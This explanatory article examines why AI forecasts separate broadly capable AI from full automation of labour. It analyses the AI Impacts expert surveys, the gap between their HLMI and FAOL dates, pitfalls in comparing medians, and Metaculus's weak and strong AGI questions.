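# Strong but not fully automated intelligence: why some forecasters expect partial capabilities before general autonomous AI

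## What separates strong machine intelligence from full automation

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often contain two dates, one for machines that are very capable across a wide range of tasks and a later one for machines that can do all human work without people. Some forecasters put a few years between the two and others put decades. In December 2024, for example, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on a survey by the research project AI Impacts. The 56-year gap is puzzling because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

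Strong machine intelligence is AI that matches or beats skilled people on a wide range of tasks but still needs people for some of the work. Full automation is the point at which machines can do all of the work without people. The gap in a given forecast is the time between these two thresholds. "Strong" here refers only to ability. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. He rejected that claim, and full automation would not settle whether he was right.

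People outside the field also distinguish between the two thresholds. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey note from the AI company Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Both can be true because a discovery is a single feat, while a job consists of many smaller tasks. Anthropic's own staff gave much higher figures, 91% and over half, but more of them still expected the discovery than the automation of their work.

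The economy could change dramatically before full automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a scenario it calls extreme, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Economic growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, even though people still do more than half of the cognitive work. These results follow from an assumed pace of AI progress and are not a prediction.

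### The choices inside a threshold

Forecasters must define a threshold before they can estimate when AI will reach it. They have to decide how many kinds of task the machine must handle, how well it must do them, whether it may ask for help, how often it may fail, and how much it may cost. They also have to decide whether physical tasks count, and whether the threshold is reached when someone could build the machine or when employers actually use it.

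In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework called "Levels of AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI with broad human-level ability.) The framework grades performance, meaning how well a system does compared with people, separately from generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it covers. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the grades in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is graded Virtuoso as a narrow system, while the general systems of around 2024 were graded only "Emerging", which is below Competent.

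Under a definition that requires only "most" tasks, a system could beat 99% of skilled adults at those tasks and be useless at the rest, which people would still have to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records a related objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the framework has only two settings for generality, narrow and general. They would use five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. The objection is serious for anyone studying the gap between strong intelligence and full automation, because a system could progress from most tasks toward all tasks without its label changing.

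Autonomy is the extent to which a system works without people setting, checking or correcting its steps. *Levels of AGI* rates it on a separate scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that this scale describes how people and the system work together, and that a system doesn't need a particular level of autonomy to reach a given grade. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and treats autonomy as a design decision, because a developer can give the user a larger or smaller part in the work with the same model, tools and environment. A person's involvement is therefore weak evidence that the system needs it, since the company may simply prefer to keep someone involved. Full automation requires that the system be able to do the work without people, even if the company chooses to involve them.

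Reliability also separates strong machine intelligence from full automation. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from a US government database of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, the best models will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. Success here means only "minimally sufficient quality", and at 88% about one task in eight would still go wrong, so someone would have to check the work to find the failures.

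Cost and physical work also separate strong machine intelligence from full automation. A machine that can do a job but costs ten times the worker's wage is skilled enough to replace the worker but too expensive. In the Levels of AGI framework, physical ability adds to generality but isn't a prerequisite for it, so a system could earn a high grade without being able to fix a tap. A threshold that covers all occupations does require physical ability, because it includes surgeons and truck drivers.

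The last choice is between feasibility, when a machine could do the work at acceptable cost, and adoption, when people use it for that work. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". A single task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to.

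How much the distinction matters depends on how quickly adoption follows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take that long, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But a computer scientist who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045 may both be right if the computer scientist means when the capability will exist and the economist means when its effects will be measurable.

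### One name, several thresholds

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the standard example of a term that covers several thresholds. AI Impacts' definition dates from its 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and requires unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that used a lower threshold for one of its samples. It required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and the H stood for "human-level". A poll of the American public used a similar threshold, based on almost all economically relevant tasks and the median human. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, set a still lower threshold, a computer able to handle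 "most human professions" no worse than an ordinary person would. Walsh took this definition from an earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. It does not mention cost and could be met while machines were still unable to do a third of all professions.

Forecasters do not reliably give earlier dates for easier thresholds. In early 2017, Walsh's 200 AI experts gave a median of 2061 for a 50% chance of machines handling most professions. AI Impacts' respondents had given the same year in 2016 for the harder threshold of every task. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who were given the same definition as Walsh's, had said 2040 a few years earlier. Walsh suspected that enthusiasts had pulled that date forward, because 72 of the 170 people in the poll came from a conference on AGI. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different samples and combined answers differently. It does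 suggest that respondents base their answers partly on a general idea of human-level AI and only partly on the definition they are given.

Specialists also confuse the definitions. AI Impacts defines full automation of labor as the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues write that it requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey instructions told respondents to ignore deployment. They also apply the "most human professions" wording to AI Impacts' HLMI figure once, though they describe the figure correctly elsewhere.

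### When there is a gap at all

If strong machine intelligence meant that machines could do every task, full automation should follow at once, because no tasks would be left for people. Grace and colleagues make nearly the same point about their own two questions, writing that reaching high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would seem to imply that full automation of labor has already happened or is close. A real gap between strong machine intelligence and full automation therefore requires a weaker definition of the former, one that leaves people some of the work.

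The years between two forecast dates can come from wording, capability or deployment. People may give different dates for what is really one event because they picture different things when they read "tasks" and "occupations", in which case the gap is only a product of the questionnaire. Capability accounts for the years that actually separate the two thresholds, since a machine that is excellent at most things may still lack dexterity or fail to keep track of a project that runs for months. Deployment accounts for years when the machine could do the work but firms, regulators or customers have not let it. It adds nothing if both dates are about feasibility, but it adds years when a forecaster dates the first threshold by what a laboratory can build and the second by what the economy has absorbed, which people do without noticing.

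### Why two medians do not give the gap

Most published forecasts are medians: the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Surveys also have to combine the forecasts of many people. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. The headline year is where the average curve crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

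With a median for each threshold, the natural move is to subtract one from the other. This can go badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster sees three equally likely futures:

| Future | Strong machine intelligence | Full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2060 | 32 years |
| B | 2032 | 2034 | 2 years |
| C | 2045 | 2048 | 3 years |

Across the three possible futures, the median date for strong machine intelligence is 2032 and the median date for full automation is 2048, 16 years later. But the median gap between the two is 3 years. These figures differ because the 2032 date comes from future B and the 2048 date comes from future C, and none of the three futures has a 16-year gap.

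The difference between the mean dates does equal the mean gap. The mean dates are 2035 and about 2047.3, which are about 12.3 years apart, and the mean of the three gaps is (32 + 2 + 3) / 3, also about 12.3 years. But that mean comes mostly from the 32-year gap in future A, so it is a poor guide to the typical case.

The difference between the medians can also understate the typical gap. With futures of (2028, 2040), (2038, 2039) and (2039, 2060), the medians are 2038 and 2040, only 2 years apart, while the median gap is 12 years. A reader can't tell from the two medians alone whether their difference is too large or too small. Finding out requires asking each forecaster directly how long the wait between the two events would be.

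### The position in late 2026

AI has come closest to the top of the scale in mathematics. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology report from 量子位, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in September 2026, and that Epoch AI, the institute behind the test, declared it saturated. This means that AI has solved every problem at least once, but not necessarily that it can solve them every time.

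In October OpenAI released more than 700 papers by an internal model, covering hundreds of open problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A month earlier the company had announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had put long-standing unsolved problems of that kind 27 years away, further off than any of the other 38 tasks. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes the progress partly to mathematical answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes. Much other work can't be checked in this way.

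People still set up the exercise. According to the blog post *New Math from OpenAI* by thezvi, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which included an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. People also had to decide what to do with the resulting proofs.

AI research shows a similar division of labour. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected a stage in which AI handles research sub-tasks by itself while people keep the high-level direction, and only later a stage in which it runs complete research cycles. The leading companies seem to be at the first stage or a little past it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), an analysis from the safety organisation Apollo Research, relies heavily on what the companies choose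 to disclose. It reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of November 2026. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still set the broader direction, and senior staff make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

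## The survey gap between automating every task and every occupation

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In every round, respondents put the automation of all occupations more than fifty years after that of all tasks. Katja Grace, who has led all four, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misconceptions about the survey have multiplied. The meaning of the gap depends a good deal on how the survey produces these numbers.

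### How the surveys work

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to its surveys. It drew on two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and on six venues from 2023. Grace and colleagues report response rates of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023 in the journal version of their paper, published in October 2025. The rate fell to 10% in 2024. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations that year, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

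At such response rates, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. When Grace and colleagues compared random samples of the two groups in 2023, they found that researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts suspects its 2024 sample contains too few people from the frontier AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. Both points cast doubt on whether the dates represent the views of the whole field. They matter much less for the comparison between the two questions, because AI Impacts assigns each respondent one of them at random. The groups answering each question should differ only by chance, so a skewed sample cannot easily explain why one group's dates are so much later than the other's.

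One group of respondents answers a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. The other group answers a series of questions about occupations. They first estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be fully automated. Next, they name an existing job they expect to be among the last to become automatable and estimate when that will happen. They answer the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation, only after these. Under both definitions, respondents disregard anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

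Respondents give their three pairs of a year and a probability in one of two ways. Half of them name the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the milestone. AI Impacts calls this the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half get the fixed-years framing and give the probability that the milestone will arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last of these is 40 years, a slip in an early survey that AI Impacts has kept so that the rounds stay comparable.)

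In the gamma curve that AI Impacts fits to the answers of respondent i, the probability that the milestone has arrived within t years is

F_i(t) = (1 / Γ(k_i)) ∫₀^(t/θ_i) u^(k_i − 1) e^(−u) du

The shape k_i sets how the curve bends, the scale θ_i stretches it along the time axis, and the factor 1/Γ(k_i) makes it level off at 1. The aggregate forecast is the average of the n individual curves, F(t) = (1/n) Σ F_i(t).

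The results for the first three rounds below come from the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues. Those for the fourth come from Portfolio, which gives only the 50% years.

| Round | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | HLMI answers | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | FAOL answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 259 | 2036 | 2138 | 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 461 | 2050 | 2164 | 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 1,714 | 2037 | 2116 | 774 |
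| 2024 | – | 2042 | – | – | 2098 | – |

The 2016 counts include answers that later rounds would have removed during data cleaning. Other accounts differ from the table by a year or two. Portfolio, for instance, lists 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, the figure AI Impacts first published, before small changes to its code and data cleaning. The journal version of the paper lists 2136 for FAOL in the 2016 survey in its text and 2138 in its table.

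The respondents behind the newest figures answered in December 2024, so none of them had seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio dates the publication to September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "sooner than we thought".

### An ordering that looks impossible

If every occupation consists of tasks, FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, so its 50% year cannot be later than HLMI's. If anything, it should be slightly earlier, because some tasks may belong to no occupation. But the respondents' answers imply a later year for FAOL in all four rounds, at both the 10% and 50% levels where both are available.

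The gap between the 50% dates was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, then shrank to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, mostly because both dates moved closer to the present. Counting from the year of the survey, FAOL was 93 years away in 2023 and HLMI 24, a ratio of 3.9. In 2024 the figures were 74 and 18, a ratio of 4.1. The 10% dates in 2023 were 2037 and 2027, or 14 years away against 4, a ratio of 3.5. People who answer about occupations therefore seem to stretch the whole schedule by a factor of three and a half to four, so the gap isn't confined to a few sceptics who give very late dates.

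Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap, and according to Portfolio, the reason was still unclear to AI Impacts after the fourth round. There are several possible explanations, and the survey's data are relevant to most of them.

### Disruption and adoption

AI Impacts tells only the HLMI group to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". If many researchers expect a war, a pandemic or a political backlash to stop AI research, only the FAOL forecasts would include that risk.

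If every respondent gave an even chance to a catastrophe that immediately and permanently ended AI research, and HLMI and FAOL were otherwise the same event, the chance of FAOL by any date would be half the undisrupted chance. FAOL would then reach 10% when HLMI reached 20%. A straight line between the HLMI points for 2023 (10% in 2027, 50% in 2047) puts that at about 2032, but the respondents said 2037. Even this extreme case doesn't delay FAOL enough to explain the 10% years, although a somewhat smaller chance of a permanent stop could push the 50% year past 2100. Such a high chance of catastrophe also fits badly with the rest of the survey, where the median respondent in 2023 put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. This isn't decisive, because disruption is a broader category than extinction. But the explanation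 also assumes that most respondents noticed the missing clause, and people filling in a 16-minute survey probably don't read that closely.

Another possibility is that respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible but when FAOL would be adopted, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy that has already changed. Grace and colleagues wrote in the preprint that their tests of the questions had made them consider this possibility, but the journal version leaves it out.

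Taken literally, the adoption reading implies that employers would go on hiring people for more than half a century after machines could do any job better and more cheaply, which would be strange. The forecasts for individual jobs don't support it either. Adoption should be faster in AI research, where employers build the machines and need no licensing board's approval, than in trucking, which has road-safety law and expensive vehicles. But in 2023 respondents put the automation of truck driving about 12 years away and that of AI research last of the four jobs, after surgery. Some respondents may well have had adoption in mind, but these answers look like judgements about how hard each job is for a machine.

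### What respondents may take a task to be

Respondents may picture desk work when they read "task" and jobs like plumbing and nursing when they read "occupation". If so, the gap would measure how long they expect robotics to lag behind software. Grace and colleagues also raised this explanation in the preprint, but the journal version again omits it.

The answers about which job would be automated last are evidence against the idea that respondents were thinking mainly of physical work. When Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into the occupational categories of the US government's O\*NET database, computer and mathematical jobs came first with 91 answers, followed by scientists (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), managers (49), and people in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). If respondents had mainly had physical work in mind, building trades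 or repair work should have been near the top, but neither is among the five largest categories. The early date for truck drivers is also evidence against this idea.

This evidence has limits. Healthcare and laboratory science both involve a lot of manual work. The five categories cover 312 answers, from a group in which 774 people gave a usable FAOL forecast, so the other answers may well include manual jobs. The respondents are also computer scientists who had just seen "AI researcher" on a list of four jobs, and some may have named it because they had just read it or because they understand it best. Still, anyone who attributes the gap to physical work has to explain why so many people in the FAOL group chose desk work as the last to be automated.

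A different reading of "task" explains the gap better. Respondents may think of tasks as short and well specified, like benchmark items, and of occupations as also including the work nobody has written down, such as deciding what is worth doing, dealing with colleagues, and taking responsibility when a project goes wrong. On this reading, a machine could do every "task" and still be unable to do a whole job.

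The 2023 survey also found this gap within a single field, AI research. Besides HLMI or FAOL, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 specific tasks, with each respondent dating four of them. Respondents put replicating a machine-learning paper 12 years away. They put running a whole study and writing it up, without further human input and at a quality that a leading conference might accept, 19 years away. They expected the job of an AI researcher to be automated later than any of the 39 tasks, more than 27 years away. To an outsider, writing papers that leading conferences accept looks like most of that job. Respondents therefore expected a delay between automating tasks and automating the job even for their own work, which involves no physical labour.

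The HLMI date also seems inconsistent with the task dates. Thirty-three of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Among the other six, the forecast was 12 years for working out the equations that govern a virtual world, 17 for wiring a new house, 22 for proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27, the longest, for solving the Millennium Prize problems. Yet the forecast for HLMI was 24 years, three years earlier than for the Millennium Prize problems, even though HLMI covers every task. This may be because different people answered the different questions. Or perhaps no human worker can solve some of these problems, in which case a machine need not solve them to outdo human workers. The simpler explanation is that most people in the HLMI group were thinking of typical tasks and not of the hardest ones.

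A third estimate in the same survey points in this direction. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time, then extended each answer in a straight line. The median area reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. An "area" here is a narrow task such as speech recognition, so one would expect this match if people answer the HLMI question with narrow tasks in mind, and it need not mean that the HLMI date is better founded.

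### The pull of the hardest case

The order of the questions may matter as much as the meaning of the words. Before respondents in the FAOL group answer the question about all jobs, they name one of the last jobs they expect to be automated and estimate when that will happen. That date is the obvious starting point for their next answer, and logically the right one, because all jobs are automatable only when the last one is. The survey doesn't ask the HLMI group to think of the last task.

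Changes between survey rounds suggest that people forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) by reasoning from the hardest job they can think of. Grace and colleagues compared the years by which respondents in 2022 and 2023 saw a 50% chance of automation, using only the fixed-probabilities framing and means that exclude the most extreme answers. The forecast for FAOL became about 38 years earlier. The forecast for the job respondents had named as one of the last to be automated became 32 years earlier and that for AI researcher 22 years earlier, while surgeon moved by 6 years, retail salesperson by 3 or 4, and truck driver hardly at all. The ranges of error are wide, from 13 to 62 years for FAOL.

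The HLMI answers show no such link to the task forecasts. Between the same two rounds, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If respondents had built their HLMI forecast from task forecasts, the dates for at least the hard tasks should have moved by a similar amount. But in the same comparison with trimmed means, the date for proving publishable theorems did not move, and the date for deducing the laws of a virtual world moved later by a few years. Something else changed people's minds about "every task", perhaps the general mood in the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

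The examples may also affect how broadly respondents read the question. The FAOL group's examples are four whole jobs, two of which respondents expected to be automated later than any task on the list. A respondent in the HLMI group might instead see folding laundry, writing a history essay, playing Angry Birds and transcribing speech. Only four of the 39 tasks are plainly physical, and if AI Impacts drew the tasks evenly, nearly two-thirds of respondents would have seen none of those four. If respondents still had such examples in mind when they dated HLMI, they might have read "every task" as "every task of this sort".

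The gap could also come from reluctance to imagine machines in charge. If machines can do every job, they can do the jobs of chief executives, generals and ministers, and it's not obvious what people would still control. A researcher who thinks of AI as a tool may find that prospect absurd or unpleasant and so predict it only for the next century. This is hard to rule out, and it would fit the many respondents who named jobs close to their own as the last to be automated. But HLMI has the same implication, since governing and managing are tasks. Many of these researchers also take disturbing outcomes seriously. In 2023 between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Reluctance could only produce the gap if the word "occupation" makes people notice an implication that they overlook when they read "every task", which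 would make this another version of the point about what comes to mind.

### How far wording alone can move a date

The size of this gap can be compared with the effect of asking for a date in two different ways. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question by giving years for fixed probabilities, and 837 by giving probabilities for fixed years. They all saw the same definition and were randomly assigned to a version. Grace and colleagues found that the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Surveys since 2016 have also produced earlier dates with fixed probabilities. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

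This effect can't have produced the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts splits both groups evenly between the two versions. But it does show that a change of wording with no change of meaning can double the forecast wait. Going from tasks to occupations roughly quadruples it. Sarma and colleagues count framing effects of this kind among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, and some are far larger. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had seen examples of low-probability events. Some other framing effect could therefore explain the fourfold gap, though a real difference between the two milestones could too.

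### Dates beyond 2100

The FAOL date is also a much less reliable measurement than the HLMI date. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed years estimated the probability of FAOL up to 50 years ahead, or 2073. Any probabilities attributed to them for later years come from the fitted curve.

Suppose a respondent gives FAOL a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 23% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1 and θ = 195 years passes almost exactly through these points. It reaches 50% after 135 years, in 2158, a date the respondent never mentioned. Somebody who thinks full automation will probably never happen could have given the same three answers, but a gamma curve cannot represent that opinion because it always approaches 100% eventually. The problem hardly arises for HLMI, because the 50% point falls within the 40 years respondents were asked about, even among those who gave the later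 dates.

When respondents are given fixed probabilities and asked for years, some name distant years and others write "never". Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years in 2023, which in practice keeps that respondent's probability curve low over any period of interest. Such answers can lower the group average considerably. If one respondent in five contributed almost nothing, the other four-fifths would have to average 62.5% before the whole group reached 50%.

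All this makes the 50% date for FAOL unstable. The 2023 FAOL curve rises by about half a percentage point a year between its 10% and 50% years, compared with two points a year for HLMI. If forecasters raised their probabilities by five percentage points, the FAOL date would move forward by about ten years and the HLMI date by two and a half. The 48-year swing between two surveys 14 months apart therefore reflects a smaller change in opinion than its size suggests. FAOL's 10% years, 2036, 2050 and 2037, have been steadier and deserve more trust.

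In his 2024 reanalysis, Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers to both questions into a single forecast, with a 50% date of 2073. Pooling makes sense if the HLMI and FAOL questions were two attempts to ask about the same event and nobody can tell which attempt went wrong. It also prevents readers from picking the date they prefer. But the result depends on how much weight each question gets, and weighting every answer equally would give HLMI more than two-thirds of the weight only because AI Impacts asked more people that question. The 2073 date is a compromise between two groups who gave very different answers, so it shouldn't be read as a typical researcher's view. It also happens to be the last year for which respondents who were given fixed years estimated a probability of FAOL.

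### What the gap says about researchers' beliefs, and how to find out more

The gap of 56 or 69 years comes from subtracting one group's date for machines that can do every task from another group's date for machines that can do every job. No respondent gave AI Impacts a forecast of the gap itself, so it is weak evidence that AI researchers expect a long interval of partial automation. It is much better evidence that most of them have no worked-out forecast of human-level AI, and that they become far more cautious when they have to picture whole jobs, especially the hardest one. That caution may reflect real knowledge, because a researcher who thinks about what colleagues do all day may remember difficulties that the phrase "every task" hides. If so, the FAOL group gave the more considered answer, and the HLMI date is too early for machines that can do everything. The survey can't settle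 this, but quoting 2047 or 2042 alone as the date by which "researchers expect" human-level AI leaves out the much later date they gave for automating every occupation.

Asking the same people both questions, in random order, would resolve much of the uncertainty about the gap. It would also help to ask them directly how many years they expect between the two milestones. If respondents who see both definitions side by side give closer dates, that would suggest the gap comes from the wording. If they still put decades between the two, they presumably believe there is some difference between doing tasks and doing jobs, and asking for their reasons would show whether they mean dexterity, judgment, adoption or something else.

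To separate the explanations, AI Impacts could also vary one feature at a time. Some people in the FAOL group would see the clause about disruption and others would not. Some people in the HLMI group would first name the hardest task they can think of and estimate when it will be automated, as the FAOL group does with jobs. If that change alone moved the HLMI forecast from the 2040s to near 2100, the order of the questions would explain most of the gap. Three features with two versions each make eight combinations, and a sample the size of the 2023 one would put more than 300 people in each.

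Some of the work can be done without a new survey, because AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers from 2023 and has since released code for analysing them. Anyone could check whether respondents who first estimated when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem gave later HLMI dates than those who first estimated when it would fold laundry. Within the FAOL group, one could compare respondents who named a manual job as one of the last to be automated with those who named a desk job. If both groups give dates around 2116, physical work does not explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers.

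## How forecasting platforms and expert panels draw the line

AI Impacts asks researchers to predict when AI will meet descriptions such as "every task" and leaves much of the interpretation to them. A forecasting platform needs more precise definitions, because somebody eventually has to decide whether the event has happened. Metaculus, which collects forecasts from its users and publishes a combined median, therefore defines its two best-known AI milestones by short lists of tests. This removes much of the vagueness but makes the dates depend on which tests the question's author happened to pick.

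### The two lists of tests

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) covers the lower milestone, and its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) covers the higher one. The table uses an early wording of the lower question, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces. It uses a copy of the higher question from a betting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

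| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Understanding and knowledge | At least 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% on average across a broad set of knowledge tests, and at least 75% on each |
| Technical problems | The 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, at the first attempt |
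| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, they ask questions designed to expose the machine. Winograd schemas are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve, such as "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall." Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game from the 1980s in which the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so a program that learns from its score gets little feedback.

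For both milestones, a single system has to pass all four tests. It must be integrated enough to explain its answers, or to report its progress while it plays or builds, so a developer can't meet the requirement by bundling four specialised programs.

The model car probably accounts for most of the delay between the two milestones. The knowledge and programming tests consist of written problems with checkable answers, and language models have improved very quickly at those. A field that has solved every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4 is unlikely to need years for interview-level programming, unless errors in the programming benchmark make a 90% score unattainable. Building the car requires a robot that can handle small parts and notice when one doesn't fit. Text alone can't teach a model to do that, and practice with real hardware is slow.

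The long Turing test is the other candidate. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong forum post, argued that the Turing test is the hardest item even on the lower list, because it is the only one where people try to make the system fail. Two hours of hostile questions would be harder still, and a very capable system would have to hide how fast it is and how much it knows. But imitating a person in conversation draws on abilities that language models already largely have, while the car requires a different kind of ability.

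Another forecast points the same way. In late October 2026, Metaculus users gave a median estimate of 28.1 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI at the time, September 2027, gives January 2030 for superintelligence. Taken literally, that is ten months before the median date for the first general AI system, which must be able to pass some exams and build a model car. This order makes most sense if forecasters expect robotics to delay general AI. It is only a hint, because 357 people answered the question about superintelligence and about 1,900 the one about general AI, and medians from different questions can't simply be added together.

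Even the higher milestone is a long way from full automation, since a system could pass all eight tests and still be unable to run a warehouse or a hospital ward. Metaculus users don't seem to expect AGI to end human work quickly. Their median forecast for the US employment-to-population ratio five years after AGI is 39.7%, against about 60% today. That would be a large loss of jobs, but the share of people in work would still be about two-thirds of today's. Only 28 people gave a forecast, and some of the remaining employment could reflect slow adoption.

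### How the dates have moved

| Reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5.2 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.1 years |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the gap between the two forecast dates shrank from about five years to about four. The date for weakly general AI, the first milestone, moved 16 months later, while the date for the second hardly changed. The smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily reflect growing confidence that AI would get quickly from the first milestone to the second. The Metaculus question by Anthony (2020) already showed a six-month delay for weakly general AI in October 2025.

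A median date can slip like this simply because time passes and the question is still open. In August 2025, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. A forecaster who held these views and then learned only that it hadn't arrived by the January date would rule out the first 25% of the probability. The new median would be halfway through the remaining 75%, at the date originally given a 62.5% chance. Linear interpolation between April 2027 and June 2030 puts that date at about November 2028. The actual median in July 2026 was a few months earlier, so the slip doesn't show that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI.

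The gap shrank again from July to October 2026, this time because the date for the first general AI system moved almost two years earlier while the date for weakly general AI moved almost one year earlier. One would expect this if people had come to believe in faster progress. Forecasts may well have shortened further since then. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, later estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate, and several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier in response.

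These medians are rough. The middle half of the October forecast for the first general AI system runs from March 2028 to October 2036, a range more than twice as long as the gap between the two medians.

### When a video game holds up the answer

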